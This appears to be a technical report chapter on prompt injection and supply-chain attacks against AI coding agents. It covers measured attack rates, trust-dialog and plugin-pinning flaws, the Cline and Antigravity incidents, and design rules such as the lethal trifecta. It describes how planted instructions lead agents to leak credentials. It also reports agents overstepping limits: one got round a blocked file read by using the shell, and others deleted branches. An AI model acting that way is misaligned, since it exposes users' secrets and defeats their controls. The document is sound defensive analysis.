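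The team put the instructions into coding rule files, which developers often copy from the internet. A script opened one of five open-source projects in the editor, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rule file, and gave it up to three minutes to respond. The team tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also tested Cursor with automatic model selection. They had turned on automatic approval, so no one reviewed the commands.

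When Cursor chose the model, agents ran a matching command in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. On a single TypeScript project, the rate across all five combinations of editor and model ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini to 83.4% for Cursor with its automatic choice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the software around the model apparently made a substantial difference.

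Success also varied with the goal. With Cursor choosing the model, average success rates across the five projects were 91.1% for instructions to explore the system, 68.2% for those aimed at credentials, and 55.6% for those to send data out (exfiltration).

An automatic rule counted a run as a success if the agent's command matched even part of the expected one, which could have inflated the results. To test this, two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The rule was right in 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the intended action in full.

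The request told the agent to follow the poisoned file, but attacks also worked without that direction. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, 18 or 19 attacks succeeded when the request didn't mention the file, compared with 15 when it did. The wording of the planted text mattered much more. Some versions worked 19 times out of 20, while others worked once or not at all. Because a rule file is meant to guide the agent, the same words in an ordinary source file might have less effect.

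Blocking the shell wouldn't have stopped every attack. In another test, the planted instruction was to put the harmful command into the project's source code, and 277 of 314 runs produced code that contained it. A developer who later ran the program would run that command too.

All these rates are for 2025 products running without approval checks. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article repeats them, but vendors have since released several generations of models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail.

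The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues used somewhat later models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. In the coding scenarios, where organisers placed the text in comments, configuration files or pull-request descriptions, 2.51% of attempts succeeded.

These figures aren't directly comparable with AIShellJack's. Participants' failed experiments all counted as attempts, and in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. But participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do, which real attackers rarely do. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

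### Why nobody can rule injection out

The argument that injection cannot be fully excluded has four premises:

1. To be useful, a coding agent has to read text that people other than its user wrote.
2. The model processes that text in the same sequence as the user's request, and any part of the sequence can affect what it does next.
3. Training determines which parts the model follows, and nobody knows how to prove that a model will follow only the right ones on every possible input.
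4. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways and adapt it to whatever defence they meet.

If all four are true, testing can't establish that an agent is immune, because the next phrasing may work where earlier ones failed.

The first premise has exceptions, since a company could restrict an agent to code and documents written by its own staff. The second describes current models and may not hold for future designs. The third reflects current knowledge, and better methods of analysing models could overturn it.

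There is good experimental evidence for the fourth. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI tried it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, whereas human attackers had succeeded in 13%. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.1 only against people would have thought it much safer than it was. Dziemian and colleagues also point to earlier defences that had no reported successful attacks until researchers designed new attacks to get past them.

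The competition's results suggest that the weakness is general. One participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks would have transferred much less often if each success had depended on a flaw specific to one product.

Still, the argument doesn't prove that a working attack exists against every model. A model could resist every attack even if nobody could prove that it does. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, which matters to a developer deciding whether to use an agent.

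When an attack rarely succeeds, the number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5%, the attacker has a 7% chance after 15 attempts and a 50% chance after 139. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again. But text planted in a popular package may reach thousands of agents with no extra work by the attacker.

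### Ranking instructions and marking untrusted text

One defense is to train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) puts system messages first, followed by the application's developer, the user and tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. In the running example, the person at the laptop is the user, and the attacker's file is tool output.

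OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, on conversations in which higher-ranking and lower-ranking messages conflicted. For example, a high-ranking message might allow only "yes" or "no", while a lower-ranking one was written to get a different reply. OpenAI kept the tasks easy so that a failure would show a mistake in ranking the messages, not a lack of ability. It graded the replies with a short program because another language model might have judged them wrongly. The tasks varied enough that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

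The model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on one test of conflicts between developer and user, and stayed at 0.86 on another test of conflicts between system and developer. The model also became more resistant to instructions planted in tool output, but its win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

Ranking instructions works best when two of them plainly conflict. If a developer asks an agent to fix a test, a planted instruction to upload a file "for diagnosis" doesn't contradict that task, because the developer said nothing about uploads. The model has to infer that the developer wouldn't want it.

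OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that this inference is getting harder because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In a test on ChatGPT, a 2025 attack email that posed as a follow-up to a staff meeting worked half the time. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

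Vendors can also train a model on attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside models that learned to resist it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found a type of direct injection that succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows much better resistance to a known kind of attack, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to kinds that nobody has found yet.

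The harness can also mark untrusted text, for example by enclosing a web page in tags and instructing the model to treat everything inside as data. David C cites Microsoft research showing that marking makes injection harder. But the tags and the instruction are tokens too, so they help only as far as the model has learned to follow them. Tenet reported that agents ran its planted code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data.

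Filters that block known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can always rephrase. David C advises using such techniques to lower the risk and distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Whether the problem is solvable

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described prompt injection as unsolved. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared it to online scams, which are "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and said its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when presenting Claude Opus 4.5, though it hoped agents would eventually handle high-value tasks without significant risk from it. Fortune (2025) reported a similar warning from the browser company Brave, which had found that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

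Models have improved considerably since then. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also tested it on 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, so a model that rarely fails against one set of attacks can fail much more often against another.

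According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, this strong result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. On Gray Swan's broader test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An approval classifier may stop some of the harmful actions that a misled model attempts, but only after the injection has worked on the model.

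Researchers outside the vendors put less weight on training. Liu and colleagues call the root cause "architectural, not behavioral" and expect filtering to remain fragile until products can separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Dziemian and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that better training alone isn't enough. They want systems that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them. David C goes furthest, suggesting that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

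OpenAI is more optimistic about models and expects a sufficiently intelligent one to resist social engineering better than a person would. It still recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund. A coding agent running without a sandbox on the developer's laptop has no comparable limit on what it can do with the cloud key.

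## Project files, plugins and packages that the agent trusts

A coding agent also runs code other than the commands its model generates. It loads project settings, connects to outside tools, and installs plugins and packages, many of which contain programs. A developer who trusts the agent is in effect trusting everyone who wrote this material or can change it later. This is called transitive trust, and the chain can be long, because a plugin may need a package written by someone the developer has never heard of.

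An attacker's file in a cloned repository could cause harm in two ways. It could contain instructions that the model follows, which is prompt injection. Or it could be a file that the harness or a package manager (a program that downloads and installs packages) executes routinely. In that case the file runs without any decision by the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent the harm.

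### Where the extra code comes from

Teams keep configuration files in the repository so that everyone works with the same setup. Some hold plain values, such as the maximum line length, but others name programs to run. A build tool's settings may list plugins to load, and some harnesses let a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as after each edit. Anyone who clones the repository gets these files along with the source code.

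Tool servers connect an agent to services such as a database or an issue tracker, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for describing tools to a model and calling them. Some servers run on another company's computers, but many run on the developer's laptop. The configuration entry for a local server is a command line that the harness runs under the developer's account.

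A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. A plugin can combine skills with tool servers in one installable package, for example a deployment guide and the tool that carries out the deployment. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open plugin standard that GitHub published in August with partners including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Google joined as a core maintainer. Because a plugin written once can now run in every compatible agent, one compromised plugin can reach the users of several products.

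Plugins can cause harm through the instructions they give the model or the code they run. Red Hat's guidance on Claude Code plugins (2026) warns that a malicious passage in an otherwise legitimate skill can direct the model to read sensitive files, and that no automated defence covers this. A plugin's executable parts can cause harm without misdirecting the model. According to Red Hat, no part of a plugin runs in a sandbox, and every part has all of the user's permissions.

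Packages are the oldest source of outside code. Package managers such as npm, which handles JavaScript packages, let a package run a script during installation. The failing test might need a dozen packages, each with its own dependencies, and the agent can install them all with one command.

### What a trust dialog asks the user to vouch for

When a developer starts an agent in a new folder, many products first prompt the developer to confirm that they trust the folder. The harness should not run anything from the project until they do.

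Answering yes covers the behaviour of every file that the harness and its tools might execute, though the question sounds as if it is only about where the folder came from. To answer it properly, the developer would have to identify those files, including any in hidden folders, and understand what each tool does with them. The developer in the example has just cloned the repository and knows only that it builds. Refusing means working without the agent, so most people probably accept. If the product remembers the answer, the yes also covers files that arrive with the next update.

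Daily AI Bites reports that the security company Adversa AI found four major agents in which one click authorises whatever code the project contains. Adversa's adviser called this "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs" (command-line programs). The convention exists because a project's tests and build scripts are themselves code, and the agent can't do its work without running them. But it leaves the decision to someone who usually hasn't read the files.

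The dialog is useful only if nothing from the project runs before the user answers. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.39, project code could run first because of a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-65099. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) traces the flaw to a command that checked which version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, was installed. When Yarn starts, even to report its version, it reads the configuration in the current folder, which can name other code to load. Refusing the dialog afterwards would not have undone what that code did.

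MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) adds that the attack required Yarn 3.0 or later on the machine and a user who started Claude Code in an untrusted folder. GitLab lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which assumes the victim doesn't have to do anything. That seems somewhat high, although starting an agent in an unfamiliar folder is exactly the situation the dialog exists for. In MITRE's record, an assessment from November 20, 2025, a day after GitLab's notice, listed no known exploitation.

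Fixing the Yarn check didn't remove the general problem, because a harness starts other helper programs before the user types anything. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight flaws that the security company Manifold found in seven command-line agents. The agents ran Git in the background to check the current branch and which files had changed. A repository's Git configuration can name a command for Git to run during that check. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user accepted the trust dialog, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user logged in. Manifold wrote that the vulnerability was "not in the model, or in anything new".

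These commands also avoided the other controls. The harness started Git itself, so there was no tool call for a permission prompt or an approval classifier to check. OpenAI, which published three flaws of the same kind in Codex, said that the command ran outside Codex's sandbox and with the user's privileges. Codex's default sandbox would normally have stopped a command from sending the cloud key over the network. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) advises developers to treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. That advice helps in cases like these only if developers apply it to the harness and its helper programs as well as the commands the model chooses.

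The Git flaws wouldn't have affected the developer in the example, because an ordinary clone doesn't copy a repository's Git configuration. To exploit them, the attacker would have had to deliver the project as an archive, through a shared folder or on a USB stick. Yarn's configuration is an ordinary project file, so a clone does include it.

The Hacker News reported that Goose, Cursor and Codex had fixes by September 2, 2026. Claude Code had a fix for one of its two flaws, but the other still worked when Manifold retested it on September 1, as did the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Anthropic had stopped Claude Code's Git check from running before the trust dialog in November 2025, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in a version from June 2026. Ordinary code editors have had similar flaws. The security company Sonar pointed to ways around the trust dialog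 in older versions of Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors, with catalogue numbers from 2021 and 2022.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin can change after someone has checked it. A plugin marketplace lists where to fetch each plugin, often a Git repository that the plugin's author controls. The author, or anyone who takes over the author's account, can replace the code the day after a review. This has happened to skills, according to *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from AIR, a company that sells protection for agent add-ons. AIR had earlier found 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

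Pinning is the usual remedy. Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so changing any file produces a different hash. A marketplace can pin a plug-in by recording the hash of the version that someone reviewed, and the agent should then install only that version. But Red Hat describes plug-in updates with no pinned version, where a user who reinstalls gets whatever the repository contains at that moment.

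AIR showed that pinning itself had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that the code it received came from that commit. A repository's owner can choose many of the names Git uses there, and Git has rules for resolving ambiguous names. A malicious owner could exploit those rules to make Git deliver different code while the agent reported a clean installation of the pinned version.

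The victim didn't have to click anything, and the attack could work even if the plugin came from a trusted marketplace and a reviewer had checked and pinned it correctly. The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that this could come from a stolen account or a change of ownership. This makes the attack harder than planting text in a public issue, but a popular plugin would give the attacker many victims at once.

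*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix in which the agent checks which commit it has actually placed on the disk and stops if it isn't the pinned one. The check has to be in the agent because the agent looks up the pinned version. According to AIR, a marketplace could block part of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain hosting sites, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

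By late September 2026, two of the four products had a fix.

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix on September 27 |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users and said on August 4 that it would not patch it |

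Many users could have missed news of the fix. Digital Matters points out that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention it. On September 18, a day after AIR went public, the flaw had no number in the vulnerability catalogue and none of the vendors had published an advisory. A company that decides when to update by reading release notes or scanning for catalogued flaws would have had no reason to update quickly.

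AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier report of hijacked skills. AIR also has products to sell, but its technical finding has outside support. Anthropic confirmed its fix, and Codex's public changelog includes an entry about verifying plugin commits.

Even when pinning works, it only ensures that the installed plugin is the version someone reviewed. It doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads while running.

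### Setup steps that fetch their content at run time

In June 2026, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from 0DIN, Mozilla's platform for reporting flaws in generative AI, showed that a repository can be dangerous without containing malicious code. The attack combined ordinary-looking setup instructions with an agent's tendency to fix errors by itself. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, Claude Code hit a routine error during setup and ran a script from the project. The script fetched a command from outside the repository and executed it, giving the attacker remote control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

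The demonstration involved both routes. The model decided to run the script, and Hall and Engelbrecht classify the attack as indirect prompt injection. But neither the instructions nor the script contained the harmful command, which the script downloaded while it was running. A person or model who read every file in the project would not have found the command, although either might have become suspicious of a script that runs whatever it downloads.

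A scanner has the same difficulty. It examines the repository's files at the time of the scan, and those files contain only an instruction to fetch something from an outside source and run it. An attacker could keep the fetched content harmless while people review the project and change it afterwards. The repository would not change, so its commit hash would stay the same and a correctly enforced pin would still match.

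A scanner that flags every script that downloads and runs code will also flag many legitimate installers, and it can't tell from the script which ones are malicious. Running the script on an isolated test machine gives more information, but only about what the download source returned to that machine that time.

### Whether agents change an old problem

Software supply chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises something the victim will install, are much older than coding agents. In *clonesafe*, bkotrys describes a developer who received a programming assignment from an apparent recruiter in April 2026 and ran the usual command to install its packages. Within ten minutes, a background process had sent out the developer's environment variables. The anecdote is unverified and comes from the page of a tool for vetting repositories, but it closely resembles Binance's account of its second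 engineer, who also ran the code without an agent's help.

Unpinned code also predates agents. Projects on GitHub often use shared actions, which are ready-made steps for automated pipelines. Red Hat warns that if a project refers to an action by branch name, each run executes whatever is on that branch at the time, often with access to deployment keys or cloud secrets.

Agents add little that is new to the risk from malicious packages, because such a package has the same authority whether a person or an agent installs it. The usual precautions still apply, including pinning versions and installing fewer packages.

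Coding agents change who chooses a package. A developer who adds one has usually heard of it or looked at its page. An agent may add one to get past an error message, and the developer may learn of it only from the agent's final report. OWASP LA (2026), the Los Angeles chapter of a software security organisation, noted in a January presentation that Claude Code flagged packages with known vulnerabilities but that "install decisions remain agent-driven". Many projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in use. This protects against unexpected changes to those packages, but a newly chosen package has no earlier entry to compare it with.

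An agent's choice of dependencies may also be easier to predict than a developer's. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers could study which dependencies a particular model tends to pick in a given situation, then exploit known flaws in those packages or plant malicious code in them. Studying one developer's habits this way would rarely be worthwhile, but a popular model picks packages for many developers. Tencent bases the warning on its own analysis and experiments, and it offers a plugin to address the problem.

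Agents also work faster than developers, and people look less closely at each step. An agent can hit an error, find a setup script and run it without pausing, whereas a developer who types each command has a chance to notice an odd one. But many developers paste installation commands from web pages without reading them, so the risk an agent adds depends on how careful the developer was before and how many of the agent's commands run without review.

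Malicious code can also use an agent already on the machine. Pillar Security describes a 2026 attack in which an intruder used a misconfigured pipeline to take over a popular GitHub repository and then published a malicious VS Code extension. The extension contained code to make victims' own coding agents collect sensitive information and send it out. Malware could always search a developer's laptop for secrets, but its author had to anticipate where they might be. An agent can work that out as it searches an unfamiliar machine.

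## Holding secrets, untrusted text and an outward channel at once

The malicious extension that Pillar Security described could benefit its author only if victims' agents could find secrets and send them out. An attacker who plants text instead of software also needs the agent to read that text. Since nobody can rule out prompt injection, some security advice is based on which of these conditions an agent meets rather than on how well its model resists injection.

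### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the combination its usual name. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to an attacker. Theft by prompt injection needs all three at once:

theft requires (private data) AND (untrusted content) AND (outward channel)

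This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent without private data has nothing to leak. An agent that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instruction. Without an outward channel, a misled agent may read the cloud key and even copy it elsewhere on the disk, but the key stays on the laptop.

This reasoning is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Willison contrasts it with filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an attack to succeed, since an agent that meets all of them may still ignore the planted text, as current models usually do.

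An agent with a shell tends to meet all three conditions without anyone having decided that it should.

| Element | What supplies it in the running example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The developer's account can read the cloud key, the Git token and every other project on the disk | Running the agent where none of these is present |
| Untrusted content | The agent opens the attacker's file while looking for the fault | Working only on text from trusted authors |
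| Outward channel | The shell can start any program that uses the network, including Git | Blocking the network or allowing only a few destinations |

In 2025 Willison worried mostly about people connecting several tools to one agent through MCP, where one tool reads private records, another fetches strangers' messages and a third can post a reply. No single vendor can fix that, because the danger comes from the combination of tools the user chooses. GitHub's official tool server already combined all three abilities in one package, since it could read private repositories, read public issues and open pull requests. A shell is a more extreme case because it can run any installed program.

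With default settings, Codex's sandbox removes the outward channel for ordinary commands, while Claude Code leaves all three elements in place.

People easily overlook outward channels. Data can leave in the address of an image that gets loaded or a link that the user clicks. Willison (2026) describes a hole in the tool that Claude's chat product used to fetch web pages. The tool couldn't visit addresses that the model made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher used the links the model followed to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

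Removing the key or network access would stop theft both by prompt injection and by a malicious package. Keeping untrusted text out of the context would stop only the first, because a package's code can steal the key without misleading the model.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Theft is only one of the things an attacker might want. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. It also borrows from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. According to Meta, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

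- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means work done in one context, so a new session starts with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't run without supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

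Properties B and C are broader than the corresponding parts of the lethal trifecta. B includes systems as well as data, and C includes deleting a file, altering a database or publishing a release. Every agent with the trifecta therefore has A, B and C, but an agent can have all three without the trifecta. For example, an agent might read public bug reports and be able to delete records from a live database, but have no way to send anything out. It can't leak the records, but a misleading bug report could still cause it to delete them.

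Meta's own coding example is an agent that runs code across a company's internal infrastructure. It needs access to production systems (B) and has to change them (C), so Meta removes untrusted input (A) by filtering everything that enters the context according to who wrote it. People review items the filter blocks by mistake. This could work inside a company whose staff write most of the code, but it wouldn't work for the developer who cloned a stranger's repository to work on it.

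Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covered only theft. But in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could make only inconsequential changes, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

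Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent but harder to apply, because whoever sets up the agent has to know which systems are sensitive, including ones that look unimportant.

### The Cline incident

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install as an editor extension or a command-line program. In December 2025 its makers set up an automated GitHub job in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude had access to a shell when it read them. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

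The sorting job could read the repository and edit issues, but it couldn't push code. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) points out that it also lacked the secrets for publishing releases. However, it shared a cache (a store of files kept to speed up later runs) with a nightly job that had those secrets. Someone who misled the agent through an issue's title could run commands in the sorting job and plant files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

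Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published the report on February 9, and then removed the job within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a release of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent.

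The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, which isn't necessarily the number of affected machines. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data, so the harm was small compared with what the token allowed.

The issue title probably led to the token theft, but the link is not fully documented. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that an attacker opened an issue containing an injection on January 28, while the job was still running. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token.

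Both rules describe the weakness well when applied to the whole chain of jobs. The sorting job took in text from strangers, the nightly job held the secrets, and both ran on machines with network access. Someone checking only the sorting job might have approved it because, although it read untrusted text and could run commands, it had no valuable credential. By Ayzenberg's definition, the cache was a sensitive system, since the release job trusted its contents. To recognize this, someone would have had to know that GitHub's caches are open to every job in a repository, including jobs not configured to use one.

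Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. The first change limits what a stranger's text can make the agent do, and the others protect the secrets if an injection still succeeds.

### The Antigravity demonstration

In the Cline case, nobody had tried to separate the two jobs' caches. Google's Antigravity, an editor built around coding agents, did restrict both access to private data and outgoing traffic when the security company PromptArmor tested it in November 2025. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how an agent running Google's Gemini model got past both restrictions.

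The researchers played a developer who gives the agent a link to a guide for connecting a program to a business service. Instructions in tiny type on the page told the agent to gather code and credentials and to open a web address with the data attached. Developers usually keep their credentials in a file that Git is set to ignore, and Antigravity's file-reading tool blocks such files by default. When the tool blocked the credentials file, the agent printed it with an ordinary shell command.

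The setting restricted one tool but left the file readable. The shell command ran with the developer's permissions, and the operating system had no record of Antigravity's rule. Gemini didn't need a sophisticated technique to find this workaround. An overeager agent might use it even without an attacker, since a refused read looks much like any other obstacle to finishing a task.

The restriction on outgoing traffic failed for a different reason. Antigravity's browser tool could visit only sites on a list, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The agent passed the address to a second agent that controlled the browser, and the credentials appeared in the researchers' log.

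PromptArmor had accepted the recommended settings, under which the agent decides when to ask for human review. The attack also needed the optional browser feature, but PromptArmor reports three other ways to get data out without it. The attack was a demonstration against a newly released product, with no known victims and no published success rate. Google already warned users about data theft when they first opened the program, so PromptArmor didn't report the findings privately before publishing them.

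A later flaw in the same product had a similar cause. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found that code could run in Antigravity's Secure Mode because one kind of tool call never reached the check that enforces the mode. Google patched the flaw on February 28, 2026. In each case, a developer who read the settings page would have counted one fewer property than the agent had.

### Harm with fewer than three properties

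An attacker's file can lead the agent to delete the developer's other projects even if the laptop is offline. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that OpenClaw can be induced to delete, overwrite or bulk-modify files, and warns of long downtime and high recovery costs. The Rule of Two covers this case because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to secrets and can change state. The trifecta doesn't cover it because it requires an outward channel.

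An agent with only B and C can cause harm without an attacker. The agents that deleted branches and uploaded a GitHub token in Anthropic's incident log were doing their users' work. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't address agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

An agent with only A and C, running in an empty sandbox, gives an attacker nothing to steal and nothing valuable to break. But when the developer later uses the agent's code outside the sandbox, a harmful command planted in it, as in Liu and colleagues' test, would run with all of the developer's permissions. An agent with only A and B can't act on anything, but it can still mislead the developer, for example by recommending a malicious package.

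### Influence that passes through files and other agents

Meta applies its rule to a single session, but an agent's files can persist from one session to the next. Many coding agents keep notes on a project or a user's preferences and load them into the context each time they start. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may store a planted instruction as a rule or preference and follow it in a later session, after the original web page or document is gone.

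Suppose the developer first runs the agent on the cloned repository without credentials or network access. The attacker's file leads the agent to add a line to the project's instruction file. The next day the developer starts a session with the cloud key and network access to deploy the project, and the harness loads that line as trusted guidance. The first session had no access to secrets and the second seemed to contain no untrusted text, so each complied with the rule by itself.

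Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested this kind of attack on Claude Code and Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files by showing it untrusted content. But instructions already planted in those files could affect both the current session and later ones, and success varied a good deal by product, model and goal. An attacker may not need the model to plant the instructions. In a test case from *AgentTrap* (2026), a helper script in a third-party skill creates a hidden instruction file that later sessions may read.

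Influence can also pass between agents working at the same time. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads email but can't see the firm's records or pay anyone. The others see private data and can change things but don't read email, so each agent complies with the Rule of Two.

Alhindi then checked the team as a whole by drawing a graph of which agents can pass text to which others. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach through any chain of messages, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

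some agent *a* is in both R(U) and R(P), and *a* can change state or send something out.

Four of the five agents met this condition. To test the danger, Alhindi sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the agent changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the firm had already approved the invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. Current models might follow such a note less often, but the path from the email to the bank would exist with any model.

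A coding team could have the same structure, with one agent that reads issues, another that edits files and a third that pushes the result. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes that the harness track these paths through the files. When an agent that has read a secret writes a file, the file gets a "sensitive" label. Any agent that reads the file also gets the label, and the harness then blocks that agent from using the network or starting arbitrary programs until an authorised step has removed the sensitive material. The guarantee covers only channels that the harness controls. Agents would also lose network access often, because many files in a working project would soon carry the label.

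### Whether useful coding work needs all three

Developers can reasonably object that an agent lacking any one of these properties isn't much use. Fixing the failing test involves private code, a stranger's file and perhaps a package download. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit within its rule, especially background work where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

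One response is to split the work into stages. Meta allows an agent's configuration to change within a session, so the agent could research on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it touches internal systems. This prevents theft, but any planted text the agent picked up on the web stays in its context and could lead it to damage the internal systems unless its access to them is also read-only.

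Separate agents avoid this if very little passes between them. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. A small program gives each report to a fresh agent that has no project files or network access, and asks whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program treats any answer other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". Even if a hostile report takes over the reading agent completely, it can send at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the agent with real authority, so it can cause a wrong answer but can't pass on an instruction.

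Alhindi similarly fixed the payments team by replacing the email agent with an ordinary parser that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. Both designs work because the useful information fits into a few fixed fields. But someone fixing a bug usually needs the full error message and the surrounding code, and Alhindi acknowledges that a parser can't help when agents need the untrusted text itself.

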